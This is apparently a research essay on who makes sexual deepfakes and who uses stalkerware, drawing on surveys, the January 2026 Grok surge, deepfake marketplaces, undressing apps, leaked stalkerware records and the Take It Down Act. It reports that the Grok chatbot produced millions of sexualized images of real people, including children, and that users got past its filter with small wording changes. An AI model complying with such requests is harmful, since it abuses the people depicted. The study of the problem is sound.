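The jokes were often less innocent than they sound. One man made a sexual image of a friend whom others were already teasing for seeming gay. The group found it funny because it humiliated him, so "for fun" and "to harm" were hardly separate motives. In another case, up to 20 members of an online group edited pictures of one member's ex-girlfriend, taken from her account on the subscription site OnlyFans. A few objected, but the group decided that she was "fair game" because she had put the pictures online herself. Flynn and colleagues interpret such remarks using an old idea from criminology,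 that offenders avoid feeling guilty by denying that anyone got hurt or that the victim deserves sympathy.

The men who wanted revenge went to much more trouble. One set up profiles on three dating apps in the name of an ex-partner who had cheated on him, put fake nudes in private folders there, and shared the folders with anyone who got in touch. He avoided source pictures that could be traced to him. Another sent edited images of a woman he had been involved with to WhatsApp groups at their workplace and to a group that included her adult daughter. The second man, who described himself as "normally not a person who would hurt anybody", was a provoked offender in Cornish and Clarke's terms, and a determined actor while his anger lasted. A warning screen probably would not have stopped him in the week after the break-up, but a year later he might not have opened the app at all.

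Two other details suggest that these people were not merely curious. All ten had shared their deepfakes, and seven had also abused real intimate images, for instance by passing round nudes that a partner had sent. Those seven could still do much the same thing without deepfake apps. However, ten volunteers can't represent everyone who makes deepfakes. In the ten-country survey, more people had made deepfakes than had shared them, so some makers must keep the images to themselves, and these interviews included none of them.

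None of the ten offenders had faced legal consequences. Three of the 15 victims went to the police, who took no action and in one case advised deleting the photo. It is therefore hard to know how many of the offenders would have been deterred by a real risk of punishment.

The survey and the Grok data differ on who the victims are. In the three-country survey, people more often reported sharing deepfakes of men (56%) than of women (41%), but about 81% of the targets in Fontana and colleagues' study of Grok looked feminine. Pranks among male friends, like the stag-party T-shirts, could explain part of the gap, since they circulate in private chats where outsiders can't count them. Unreliable survey answers could also contribute.

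### The Grok surge of January 2026

Before Grok offered the function, plenty of people wanted sexual deepfakes but relied on others to make them, and two studies found that most of their requests went unfulfilled. *It Takes a Forum*, a 2026 study of the online communities that produce these images, counted 17,702 requests, of which only 62 got a response. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (Cui, Wu and Zhang, 2026) found that 22.6% of 16,876 requests on the message board 4chan were successful. Three-quarters of the 4chan requests were for images of people who weren't famous.

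xAI, the company that makes Grok and owns X, added image editing to the chatbot in December 2025. On 31 December its head, Elon Musk, posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature exploded. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, used data from an analytics company to count the images that Grok posted on X. There were 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December to 8 January, about fourteen times as many.

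Three groups estimated how many of the images were sexual:

- For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 images from the first week of January through two AI models, one to find women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They put the share at 41% or more, which makes at least 1.8 million sexualized images of women.
- The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, took a random sample of 20,000 images and classified 12,995 of them as sexualized, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*. Scaled up to all 4.6 million images over 11 days, that is about 3 million. The sample included 101 sexualized images of children, which implies some 23,000 in total.
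- Bouchaud (2025), in *Grok Unleashed*, a report for the research group AI Forensics, collected 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January and found people in minimal clothing in 53% of them.

Much of the difference comes from definitions. The Center counted men and children as well as women, and it counted anyone in swimwear. All three estimates are based on what the pictures showed, so they include some that people requested of themselves. These are probably a small share, since users wrote as if they were the person pictured in only 57 of the 1,526 requests for a sexualized image in Fontana and colleagues' later sample. Even the lowest estimate is more than forty times the number of videos on MrDeepFakes at its peak, although a still picture takes much less work to make than a video.

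The surge is the best evidence that many people will make sexual deepfakes if a mainstream product lets them. But it doesn't isolate the effect of ease, because Grok could already edit pictures before 31 December. The new factor that day was publicity. A famous man had treated the feature as a joke, and anyone scrolling through X could see strangers using it without being punished. In *Grok’d*, the research organization CIR reports that it collected 1,625 abusive requests in one hour on 7 January and that more than half contained similar or repeated wording. Many users seem to have been copying each other. This fits Cornish and Clarke's claim that mundane offenders need an excuse as well as an opportunity.

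Determined people used Grok too. Indicator's *Grok brings nonconsensual image abuse to the masses* mentions Telegram users who traded tips on generating convincing images. It also mentions sexual images of children aged 11 to 13 that people had made with Grok's separate app.

### What the restrictions changed

On 8 January, X limited image generation by the Grok account to paying subscribers, and Conger and colleagues report that the number of images fell significantly. About a week later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people into revealing clothing. Grok then mostly stopped producing bikini pictures but still put women into leotards and one-piece swimsuits.

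A drop after a small fee suggests that many of the users were casual. But neither rule applied to Grok's own app and website, where anyone could still make sexual images in private. The website required no login, bank card or proof of age when CIR tested it around 9 January. In only 15 minutes, CIR's analysts also found two workarounds on X that people were using to create sexual images of children. The public count therefore can't show how many users gave up and how many found another way to make the images.

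Fontana and colleagues measured what was left on X. Between 19 February and 27 March 2026, they collected about two million conversations by repeatedly sampling Grok's public replies, then looked at the 50,041 in which Grok had made an image that they could still retrieve. An AI model flagged 2,643 of these in which a user seemed to have asked for a sexualized picture of a real person and Grok complied. One of the researchers then checked every flagged case and confirmed 1,526, about 3% of the 50,041 conversations.

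That is far below the 41 to 65% of early January. Fontana and colleagues don't claim a decline, because they have no January figures of their own and their definition required an explicit request. But the definitions would have to differ enormously to explain the whole gap, so the share of public images that were sexual almost certainly fell a great deal. The filter still clearly let sexual images through. Of the 1,526 requests, 60% asked for more revealing clothing, 42% asked for clothes to come off, and about 5% asked for the bikinis and other swimwear that X had promised to block. Users got much of what they wanted through small changes, such as a shorter hem or a more transparent fabric.

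### How requests were spread over accounts

Nobody has published a measure of how concentrated January's abuse was among users. CIR reported that prolific accounts were responsible for a substantial part of the abuse it collected, but it gave no percentage and had found the requests by searching for keywords. Six of the 20 most active accounts it found had joined X in 2025, while several of the others were much older, which doesn't suggest that most heavy users opened new accounts for the purpose.

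Fontana and colleagues counted requests per account in their later sample. Of the 19,998 users who got Grok to make an image, 839 (4.2%) had at least one confirmed sexualized picture of a real person.

| | Accounts | Cases | Share of cases | Cases per account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine most active accounts | 9 (1%) | 309 | 20% | 34 |
| Other repeat requesters | 161 (19%) | 548 | 36% | 3.4 |
| One-time requesters | 669 (80%) | 669 | 44% | 1 |

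The data support both readings. Four in five requesters appear only once, and together they account for more than twice as many cases as the nine busiest accounts. Yet the most active fifth of requesters account for 56% of cases, which is close to the figure for ordinary crime. Martinez and colleagues found that the top fifth of offenders commit about 58% of crimes. The top 1% of requesters account for 20% of cases, compared with the 17% that the Pareto formula predicted for crime. Making sexual images with a chatbot thus seems to be about as concentrated as crime in general, and much less concentrated than the phrase "tiny minority" suggests.

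The figures also allow a rough estimate of what bans could achieve. If X had closed each account after its first confirmed case and nobody had come back under a new name, that would have prevented 687 of the 1,526 cases, or 45%. The other 839 were first cases, which X could have prevented only by refusing the request. Closing just the nine busiest accounts at the start would have prevented 20% of the cases.

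These numbers come from a sample of Grok's conversations, so they leave out some of what each user did. Someone who appears once may have made five requests, so the true share of one-time users is probably lower than 80%. One person may also have used several accounts. Both errors make the harm look less concentrated than it is.

The date of the sample probably has the opposite effect. By late February, only paying subscribers were supposed to be able to make images with Grok on X, and they had to find a request that the filter would allow. Free users in early January faced neither barrier, so one-time users may well have made up a larger share of users then, and produced a larger share of the images. The late February sample still had a strikingly large number of one-time users, but the fee would not have deterred people who already subscribed to X for other reasons.

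### The harm from a single image

All these shares count every image as equally bad. The targets in Fontana and colleagues' sample included celebrities, online personalities and people with no public role. Private individuals made up about 23% of the targets, but this figure is very rough because the AI model that sorted the targets was right only about half the time. Requests were spread widely even among famous people. The two most frequent targets, the singer Billie Eilish and the actress Sydney Sweeney, each appeared in only 28 conversations.

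We don't know whom the nine busiest accounts targeted, and this could change the result. If one-time requesters mostly targeted people they knew, and each of their images did twice as much harm as other images, they would account for 61% of the harm instead of 44%.

A single image that may have taken a minute to make can probably do lasting damage. One of the Australian victims was at work when she started getting messages about an OnlyFans account that someone had opened in her name, with her face on another woman's body. Another said that her ex-partner, who faked images of her, wanted to humiliate her in front of her family because she was leaving him. The legal scholar Clare McGlynn and colleagues, cited by Fontana and colleagues, interviewed 75 people and found that victims of image-based abuse in general suffered isolation and a breakdown of their social lives, well beyond the first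 distress.

Many casual users can also target the same victim. On X, users altered photos of a woman known as Mikomi, who has survived cancer, and one asked Grok to make her bald as if she had the disease. She posted that she didn't consent, but told Bloomberg that it made no difference: "Blocking Grok does not work. Nothing works" (*Musk’s Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X*, 2026). She couldn't leave X because she needed it for her job. Up to 20 people edited the pictures of the woman targeted by the Australian group. Each of them may have done only a little, and banning any one would have made almost no difference to her.

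## The sites, sellers and apps that supply sexual deepfakes

Someone who makes a sexual deepfake usually relies on the work of strangers. Programmers write face-swapping software, and other people adapt AI models to generate images of a particular woman. App operators run such models on websites where users upload photos. Hosting companies keep the websites online, advertisements and search engines bring in customers, and payment firms collect the fees. People who don't want to use these tools themselves can pay a seller for a finished video. If only a few companies or people fill one of these roles, restricting them could affect many users at once.

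### Who posted the videos on MrDeepFakes

MrDeepFakes, which opened in 2018, combined a free video site with a forum where members exchanged advice and commissioned videos. *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* uses public data collected from the site in October and November 2023. At that time, 1,880 users had posted the site's 42,986 videos, and the forum had about 611,000 profiles. The number of uploaders was about 0.3% of the number of profiles, and they had posted an average of about 23 videos each. The site's 1.5 billion views averaged about 800,000 per uploader.

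The most active 657 uploaders, 35% of the total, had posted over 95% of the videos. They averaged at least 62 videos each, while the other 1,223 averaged fewer than two. Posting on MrDeepFakes was much more concentrated than ordinary crime, where the top 35% of offenders commit about 67% of offences, according to the formula fitted earlier. The study doesn't report the share posted by the top 1% or 10%, so it's unclear whether a few dozen people posted most of the 657 users' videos.

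The site favoured its regular producers by giving 488 users "verified" status, which let them sell downloads, skip moderation and appear more prominently. Applicants needed at least three videos on the site and had to explain how they made them. A quarter of the video descriptions invited viewers to get in touch privately, which made many of the free videos advertisements as well.

Some victims were on the site because of just one or two uploaders. The researchers found 38 Guatemalan newscasters, most with very few social media followers, in more than 300 videos, all posted by the same two users. The site's rules allowed only celebrities, for example people with at least 100,000 Instagram followers, but nobody seems to have enforced this. Banning the two users would have removed all of those videos, but it would have done little for the ten most popular targets, who each appeared in 400 to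 900 videos.

### Sellers and buyers

Buying on the forum was much less concentrated among a few people than uploading was. By November 2023, 707 people had posted 830 requests for paid work, and over 90% of these people had posted only one. Some probably returned to the same seller in private, so the true share of one-time buyers is likely lower.

About 228 users replied to requests, paid or free, and 10 to 15 of them replied far more than the rest. One seller answered 531 of the 1,241 requests, or 43%. Many of these replies were stock messages inviting the buyer to talk in private, so the counts measure how heavily a seller advertised rather than how many videos they sold.

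Sellers quoted an average of $87.50 for a video, but that figure comes from only 58 posts that gave a price, and those prices ranged from $1 to $1,500. A moderator warned buyers that anything under about $50 would be poor work. Someone who writes a brief, negotiates with a stranger and pays $87.50 in cryptocurrency is hardly acting on impulse. One-time buyers on this forum may therefore have been more determined than one-time users of Grok.

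Most buyers wanted deepfakes of celebrities, but in eight of 263 sampled paid requests, the buyer stated that the target was not a celebrity. One buyer wanted a video of a girl he "liked", and another wanted one of his partner. The second buyer later reported that a seller had made the video from a few photos and delivered it within a week.

### Software and shared models

Most of the site's videos were made with two free programs, of which members preferred DeepFaceLab. Its main developer and several people who co-wrote the academic paper describing it appeared to be active members of the forum. Users needed a powerful graphics card to run it, and moderators recommended collecting 3,000 to 15,000 pictures of the target's face.

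Two companies tried to make this harder. In May 2022 Google banned deepfake training on Colab, a service that gives people free computing power. Forum members soon shared a workaround that one of them said would take half an hour at most. In August 2024 GitHub, the main website for sharing code, disabled DeepFaceLab's page for breaking the site's rules. The researchers concluded from the forum's discussions that such measures make the abuse harder and more expensive but don't end it. The measures may put off people with less skill or money, but the researchers had no count of how many gave up.

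Newer image generators let one person adapt a model to draw a particular woman, using as few as 20 photos, and then share the file with anyone who wants it. *Deepfakes on Demand* found 34,439 models labelled "Celebrity" on the model-sharing site Civitai at the end of 2024. People had downloaded them nearly 15 million times, an average of more than 400 downloads per model. The models came from 2,804 uploaders, one of whom had posted 975. Half of the uploaders had posted one model each, and together they supplied 4% of the total.

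Not all of these models were sexual. About 15% were labeled "sexy" and well under 1% "nude", although Civitai's rules against sexual images of real people gave uploaders a reason to avoid those labels. Tips can't have motivated most uploaders, since they came to about $1,500 in total, or four cents a model. Some may have earned more from commissions. Researchers at Stanford and Indiana University found that most of the paid requests on Civitai were for model files of this kind rather than finished images, according to Biometric Update's *AI platforms flippant about stopping deepfake porn; authorities stepping in*.

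Civitai banned models of real people in 2025. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026), citing the news site 404 Media, reports that users then copied more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, another model-sharing site. That is about one-seventh of the number that *Deepfakes on Demand* had counted. *From Celebrities to Anyone* traced 1,451 sexual models that 4chan users had linked to, and 98.7% of the links led to a single archive site. Hugging Face or Civitai had originally hosted nearly all the models there, and 63% had since disappeared from the original site at least once. A new host can replace an old one because the files are easy to copy.

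### Undressing apps and the companies they rely on

Someone who uses an undressing app, or "nudifier", needs neither a model file nor a seller. *From Celebrities to Anyone* cites an audit of 20 such websites by Cassidy Gibson and colleagues, in which the cheapest charged six cents an image. At that rate, the average price of a video bought on MrDeepFakes would have paid for more than 1,400 images.

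Ding and colleagues bring together three estimates of the size of this business:

- Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, tracked 34 providers and counted over 24 million unique visitors to their sites in September 2023.
- The publication Indicator examined 85 websites and put the business at more than $36 million.
- The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, found 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's that could undress women in photos or put them in bikinis. People had downloaded these apps more than 705 million times, and the apps had taken in $117 million.

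The last figure works out to about 17 cents per download, so the great majority of those who installed the apps probably paid nothing. Many may also have wanted an ordinary photo editor or face-swapper, since the investigators counted apps by their capabilities, whatever customers used them for. We can't tell from downloads or visits how many people made a sexual image of someone they knew, or how many each of them made.

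The websites depend on large companies. Amazon or Cloudflare provided hosting or content delivery for 62 of the 85 sites in Indicator's audit, and 53 let customers log in with a Google account. The apps also reach users through social media. Graphika reported that links to them on sites such as Reddit and X increased by 2,000% in 2023, and journalists documented thousands of ads for them on Instagram. In 2025, 47 state attorneys general asked search engines to steer people away from the apps and asked Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and other payment firms to stop serving the sellers.

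Losing Google log-in would inconvenience an operator, who could replace it with an email form. It might matter more to a customer who has to create an account and find another way to pay while already half ashamed of what he is doing. Google and Apple removed dozens of the apps after press coverage. Those removals could have tested this, but Ding and colleagues still list the knock-on effects of such measures as a subject for future research. They also note that the apps rarely disclose which AI model they run on. It's plausible that most depend on the same few open-weight models, but nobody has shown this.

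### Celebrity videos and images of acquaintances

Public deepfake videos of celebrities seem to come from a small number of people, and private images of acquaintances from a large number. The evidence about celebrity videos is fairly good, at least for MrDeepFakes. The evidence about private images is mainly surveys in which about 1% of adults admit to having made a sexual deepfake, and the popularity of apps whose customers nobody has studied directly.

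| Group | Size | How activity is spread |
|---|---|---|
| People who posted videos on MrDeepFakes | 1,880 | 35% of them posted over 95% of the videos |
| People who made paid requests there | 707 | Over 90% made one public request |
| People who shared celebrity models on Civitai | 2,804 | 50% of them shared 96% of the models |
| People who posted sexual deepfakes on 4chan | Unknown | 61 named users posted 21% |
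| Customers of undressing apps | Unknown | Unknown |

A few people can also make a lot of the sexual deepfakes of ordinary women, when those who want the images can't make them and have to ask. *From Celebrities to Anyone* identified 24,105 sexual deepfakes on 4chan's board for adult requests over 41 days in early 2026, and about 56% of them showed people who weren't famous. The 61 users who had a fixed name and had posted at least five items supplied 4,981 of the deepfakes, and the busiest posted 780.

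The true concentration is probably higher than 21%, because about 91% of posts on the board were anonymous and the named users may have written some of them. But the data can't rule out that thousands of different people made the remaining 79%.

These producers also increased demand. Requests peaked when the most prolific of them opened new threads. Six of the top ten set rules about whom they would depict, and some producers accepted only people the requester knew in real life. Some asked for the woman's name and her relationship to the requester, which made the result more dangerous for her. Seventeen of the 61 also gave others practical advice on making deepfakes themselves. Banning one of these producers could therefore prevent more images than just his own, provided no one took his place.

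Undressing apps let people who want a sexual deepfake make it themselves. The number of makers therefore rises towards the number of people who want one, and suppliers become the only small group left to act on.

### What followed the closure of MrDeepFakes

The loss of one supplier was enough to end MrDeepFakes, a site with some 650,000 users. In early May 2025 the site announced that it was closing for good because a "critical service provider" had "terminated service permanently" and it had lost data. About a week earlier, on 28 April, the US House of Representatives had passed the Take It Down Act, a law against publishing intimate images without consent. The site's notice didn't name the provider, and no one has confirmed that the law prompted the provider's decision.

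Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, studied three other sites: 4chan and two forums that they call Website A and Website B. For each site, they forecast posting in the deepfake section from posting in the other pornographic sections, weighted so that the combination closely matched the deepfake section before the House vote. They then compared the forecast with actual posting over the next 23 weeks.

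| Section | Posts per week, compared with the forecast | Newly active contributors per week, compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | +737 | +111 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | +103 | +11 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | +17 (not significant) | No reliable forecast |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | −65 (not significant) | No reliable forecast |
| 4chan, adult requests | +3,294 | Unknown, because posters are anonymous |

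They also read the opening posts of 1,000 threads on the 4chan board and found that 86% asked for a sexual deepfake. They conclude that the law and the closure moved activity to other sites without reducing it.

The results are good evidence against a large and lasting fall in posting, but weaker evidence that the closure caused the rise. On Website A, posting rose above the forecast in March, before either event and around the time of a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. 4chan was also offline for eleven days in April. The forecasts relied on sections that had little to do with AI, so if better image generators made deepfakes more popular everywhere that summer, the method would attribute that to the closure. On Website B, an "AI-generated" picture does not necessarily show a real person.

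The increase on Website A also seems too large to have come only from former MrDeepFakes uploaders. MrDeepFakes gained about 140 videos a week on average from its opening until November 2023, and Website A's increase in forum posts was about five times as large. The comparison is rough, because MrDeepFakes's weekly rate was rising and a forum post is not the same as a video. Some uploaders probably did move to Website A, since many had moved before, when Reddit banned its deepfake forum in 2018 and MrDeepFakes opened a week later.

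Sellers may have moved to ordinary freelance marketplaces. *From Underground to Mainstream Marketplaces*, by Dawoud, Cuevas and Sundara Raman, found 593 listings for AI-made sexual material on Fiverr in November 2025, although the site bans sexual content. About 83% advertised services, such as face-swapping, that could produce a deepfake of a real person. Three-quarters of the sellers had joined Fiverr that year, compared with 28% in the site's ordinary AI categories, and the number of newcomers jumped in July, August and November. The researchers suggest the closure of MrDeepFakes as a possible reason.

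However, they did not trace any seller from one site to the other, and the first jump came two months after the closure. A single snapshot can also mislead, because if Fiverr deletes such sellers when it notices them, most of those remaining will be recent arrivals whatever the year. Many of the listings offered invented models for subscription sites, and only 1.4% required a photo of a real person.

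Fiverr is also a small part of the trade. Fewer than half of the listings had made a sale. Based on reviews and prices, the listings with sales had earned an estimated average of $575 each, or roughly $150,000 in total, and the top 10% of sellers took 61% of that. The undressing websites' estimated $36 million is more than 200 times the Fiverr total.

### The Take It Down Act

The Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, whether real or AI-made. Since 19 May 2026, platforms have also had to offer a clear way to report such images, remove them within 48 hours of a valid request and delete identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces these duties.

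The FTC began with letters from its chair to the heads of twelve companies shortly before the deadline, according to Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*. On 20 May Newsroom America reported warning letters to a dozen websites, which may be the same ones. In September the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) asked victims to report platforms that had missed the 48-hour limit.

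Indicator checked 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline and found some way to report these images on all but one, Apple's App Store. But when researchers tested X's reporting system in 2024, before the law existed, X failed to take down the deepfakes they had flagged. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy researcher at Stanford, worries that platforms will also remove too much. They face large fines for leaving an image up and none for wrongly removing one in good faith, so she expects them to delete lawful material, including sex workers' own pictures and political speech.

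The removal duty works best for a victim who knows about the image and can find it on a cooperative platform. It would have done little for the girls in Louisiana, whose classmates shared the pictures in messages that vanished within seconds. It also doesn't help much against forums like 4chan that make little effort to moderate. In both cases, protection depends on the criminal penalty, which deters only people who expect to be identified.

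A ban might deter some suppliers. In early 2024, when members of MrDeepFakes asked a staff member about a possible federal ban, the staff member replied that it would be a chance to do something else without feeling bad about quitting. In Europe, where rules vary by country, the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO) reports that explicit bans on deepfake pornography seem to have a mild deterrent effect. The increase that Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured came before the removal duties took effect, so it can't show whether those duties work.

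The Act does not cover the makers of models and apps, and most state laws don't either. Ding and colleagues reviewed 63 state laws and found that only five explicitly dealt with technology companies. Tennessee's law applies to tools designed to create such images, which covers an undressing app but not a general image generator. Arkansas lets its attorney general sue the developer of any image generator that lacked reasonable safeguards and was used to make such images. That could include a dual-use product such as Grok.

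In May 2026 Minnesota went further and banned websites and apps from letting users "nudify" pictures at all. xAI sued to block the law. In *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, Masnick (2026) has no sympathy for xAI or undressing apps, but argues that the law is probably unconstitutional because it is so broad.

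## Who buys stalkerware and whom they watch

*Stalkerware* is an app that one person puts on another's phone to secretly follow their messages, photos, calls or location. The buyer usually needs the victim's phone in hand once to set the app up, whereas anyone can make a deepfake of a stranger from a photo. The buyer typically pays for a subscription and watches from a website or a second phone.

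Sellers often market these apps as parental monitoring, and some parents do use them that way. The makers of Catwatchful presented their Android app as a child monitor, but they also assured customers that they could use it to watch a phone without its owner knowing (Daigle, 2025, *taking over 60k spyware user accounts*).

Someone who completes all these steps has gone to more trouble than a Grok user who types one sentence. The typical stalkerware user therefore looks more determined than casual, though not necessarily skilled. Leaked records suggest that many people who open an account never complete the steps.

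### The leaked customer records

Most of what outsiders know about the size of this market comes from data that sellers failed to secure. SpyX was the 25th phone-surveillance service since 2017 to be breached or expose its data, according to a count by the news site TechCrunch cited in TechRadar's *Stalkerware data breach potentially hits over 2 million users*. TechCrunch also reported on each of the leaks below, and most other coverage draws on its work.

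| Service | Made public | What leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Cocospy, Spyic and Spyzie | February 2025 | 3.2 million customer email addresses |
| SpyX and two clones | March 2025 | 1.97 million account records |
| Catwatchful | July 2025 | 62,050 accounts and data from 26,000 phones |
| Several brands linked to Struktura | February 2026 | 536,000 purchase records |

Cocospy, Spyic and Spyzie are nearly identical apps that shared a flaw, which a researcher used to collect their customers' email addresses. The 3.2 million figure is the sum of the three apps' counts in Malwarebytes' *Millions of stalkerware users exposed again* (2025). The researcher also gave the addresses to Have I Been Pwned, a service that lets people check whether their details have leaked. The service listed 1,798,059 addresses for Cocospy and 875,999 for Spyic, according to *Stalkerware Apps Cocospy and Spyic Expose Personal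 Data of Millions of Users* (Apostol, 2025). Those add up to 2.67 million, but CyberInsider (2025) reports only 2.65 million different addresses for the two apps, so some 20,000 to 30,000 must be on both lists, or about 3% of Spyic's.

Few customers seem to have tried both brands, unless they used a new address each time. About half of the leaked data was not already in Have I Been Pwned. That would fit buyers who opened an email account just to buy stalkerware, but many ordinary addresses have never leaked.

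The number of leaked email addresses also doesn't show how many phones were watched. The 2.4 million addresses in an earlier leak from mSpy, another large brand, came with messages to its support team and included those of potential customers, according to teiss' *Massive data breach hits Ukrainian surveillance software company mSpy*. Some leaked details belong to victims. Have I Been Pwned's *SpyX Data Breach* (2025) describes Apple logins, with passwords, that customers had probably used to monitor people through their online accounts.

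Apostol (2026), in *Stalkerware Data Breach*, describes the Struktura records as the payment records of more than 500,000 individuals. But each line seems to be one transaction, and the data contain no payment dates, as TechRadar's *Huge stalkerware data breach sees 500,000 records leaked by hacktivists* notes. A customer who renewed every month could fill twelve lines in a year, so the number of people may be much lower. One of the products, Peekviewer, was formerly called Glassagram, which suggests a tool for looking at Instagram accounts, so some purchases may not have put an app on anyone's phone.

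None of these records shows why the buyer bought the software. Malwarebytes' *Catwatchful "child monitoring" app exposes victims' data* states that domestic abusers are the most common users of stalkerware. That is plausible given how the sellers advertise, but the company gives no figures for how many users are abusers, parents or employers.

### Catwatchful's accounts and phones

The Catwatchful leak is the most informative because it covers phones as well as accounts. Daigle found 62,050 accounts in June 2025, and TechRadar's *Security breach reveals Catwatchful spyware is snooping on thousands of phones* reports that the phone data of 26,000 victims was at risk, or 0.42 phones per account. If no account was linked to more than one phone, about 36,000 accounts (58%) were linked to none, and the share would be higher if some were linked to several.

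Many of the empty accounts have mundane explanations. Catwatchful offered a three-day free trial, which Daigle used, and the first entry in the database is a demonstration login. Some accounts dated from 2018, so their owners may have stopped watching years earlier. But others presumably belonged to casual users who signed up in a jealous moment and then gave up because of ordinary obstacles, such as the price or trouble getting hold of the phone, or thought better of it.

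The same ratio would give about 1.3 million watched phones for Cocospy, Spyic and Spyzie. This is little better than a guess, because the share of empty accounts depends on each seller's prices and free trials.

The ratio also can't show how the phones were distributed among the accounts that had any. If 100 accounts watched 100 phones each and another 16,000 watched one each, the total would still be 26,000 phones, but 100 customers would be watching 38% of them. A jealous husband is unlikely to watch 100 phones, though an employer or a private investigator might. The stolen database included tables linking accounts to devices, which could have shown the distribution, but Daigle published only the totals.

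### How common partner surveillance is

Surveys find that digital monitoring is common, but they define it much more broadly than stalkerware. *Technology-facilitated abuse* (Powell, Flynn and Hindes, 2022) surveyed 4,562 Australian adults and found that 19.4% had at some time monitored or controlled another person through technology, and 33.7% had experienced it. This included pressing someone for a password, and the other person could be a partner, relative, friend or colleague. The 19.4% is still more than five times the share of Australians who admitted in a later survey to making, sharing or threatening to share a sexual deepfake. About a quarter of the respondents came from an opt-in online panel, a type of sample that tends to attract careless answers.

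Narrower questions produce much lower figures:

- Among Australian nurses, midwives and carers, 3.0% of women and 3.7% of men reported that someone had tracked them without consent, according to *You can’t swim well if there is a weight dragging you down*.
- In a representative survey of 1,517 Lithuanian adults, 265 had experienced stalking of any kind, 102 of them by a current or former partner, as Jarutienė, Laurinaitytė and colleagues (2025) found in *Characteristics and Consequences of Intimate and Non-Intimate Partner Stalking in Lithuania*. That is about 7% of the sample.

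*Technology-Facilitated Intimate Partner Violence* (Storey and Pina, 2025) reports that the share of people who admit to abusing a partner through technology ranges from 0.6% to 82% across studies. The range is this wide mostly because researchers asked different questions of different groups.

In the survey by Powell and colleagues, 22% of women and 16% of men admitted to monitoring or controlling someone. The harm may still fall more heavily on women. Among victims of any abuse through technology, 26% of women said the abuser had made them fear for their safety, compared with 13% of men.

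Powell and colleagues report offenders' motives only for all kinds of technological abuse combined. About a third of offenders wanted to express anger and 11% wanted to control the other person. Another 31% thought the other person was okay with it, but only 16% of victims said they had been. The two groups were not describing the same incidents, but the gap suggests that many offenders were excusing themselves. Some may have seen nothing wrong with what they did. eSafety's *Track harass repeat attitudes around tech based coercive control* (2025) found that men and younger Australians were more likely than others to accept behaviour such as tracking a partner's location.

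### Ordinary apps, shared accounts and location tags

People who want to watch a partner often don't need stalkerware. Storey and Pina read the records of 554 cases of online abuse by a current or former partner reported to The Cyber Helpline, a British charity. The charity classed only 14 cases (2.5%) as interference with a device, for example through malicious software, and 44 (8%) as unauthorised access to accounts or devices. The most common methods were simple, such as messages on social media.

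These figures probably understate the use of stalkerware, because victims can't report an app they haven't noticed. Many of the cases also involved blackmail by someone the victim had met briefly online, who would have had no chance to touch the victim's phone. In the 282 cases that involved a longer relationship, the shares rose to 5% for interference with a device and 15% for unauthorised access to an account, so account access was still more common.

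Storey and Pina cite work by Diana Freed and colleagues, who concluded that partners are the hardest attackers for security systems to deal with. They know the victim's habits, can often guess the passwords, and sometimes own the phone or pay for the account, so the software treats them as legitimate users.

Many tools with a legitimate purpose can also be used to spy on someone. *Thwart Me If You Can* (2025) points out that a phone finder, meant for lost phones, can be used to track a wife. *Surveillance Disguised as Protection* (2025) cites a study that examined 51,868 apps in Google's store and classed 3,988 as dual-use, including many for parental control. *Supporting Socially Constrained Private Communications with SecureWhispers* (2025) cites a survey that found more than 2,000 different devices on sale online that could be used to spy on a partner, and many of the sellers advertised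 them for that purpose.

Safe and Equal's *How perpetrators use technology as a tool for abuse* describes a survey of Australian support workers, who reported that almost one in three victims of family violence had an abuser who tracked them by GPS. That was more than three times the figure from 2015. The workers were describing people who had sought help, so the rate among all couples must be far lower.

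Bluetooth tags such as Apple's AirTag, which people buy to find their keys or luggage, have made tracking even cheaper, and they don't require access to the victim's phone. Since 2024, both iPhones and Android phones have been able to warn their owners when someone else's tag seems to be travelling with them. The warnings don't require identifying the stalker in advance, and they leave the tag useful for finding keys.

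### One victim at a time

Partner surveillance appears to be spread across many offenders who each have one or a few victims. An offender who needs access to a victim's phone, password or car can watch only a limited number of people at once. A company that closed the accounts of its most active customers would therefore miss most of the harm. On the deepfake pornography site MrDeepFakes, by contrast, about a third of the uploaders had posted nearly all the videos.

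But someone who watches one person at a time may still watch several partners in succession. Powell and colleagues asked offenders only about their most recent victim, so a man who had monitored five girlfriends would have given the same answer as one who had gone through his wife's messages only once.

In the sample, 1,537 people had experienced monitoring or control and 886 admitted to it, which gives a rough average of 1.7 victims per offender. The true average is lower if many offenders kept quiet, and higher if many victims had several offenders. An average of 1.7 is weak evidence against a prolific minority. If four-fifths of offenders had one victim each and the rest averaged 4.5, the overall average would still be 1.7, but the repeat offenders would account for 53% of the victims. The surveys and leaks are thus compatible both with mostly one-time offenders and with a minority of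 repeat abusers who cause half of the harm.

A few offenders can cause most of the harm even when each has only one victim, because some monitor for much longer than others. Suppose 100 people each monitor a partner, and 80 stop after two weeks while the other 20 continue for two years. Those 20 have 20% of the victims but account for 93% of the days of surveillance. An app makes it easy to continue, because after one setup the information keeps arriving for as long as the buyer pays.

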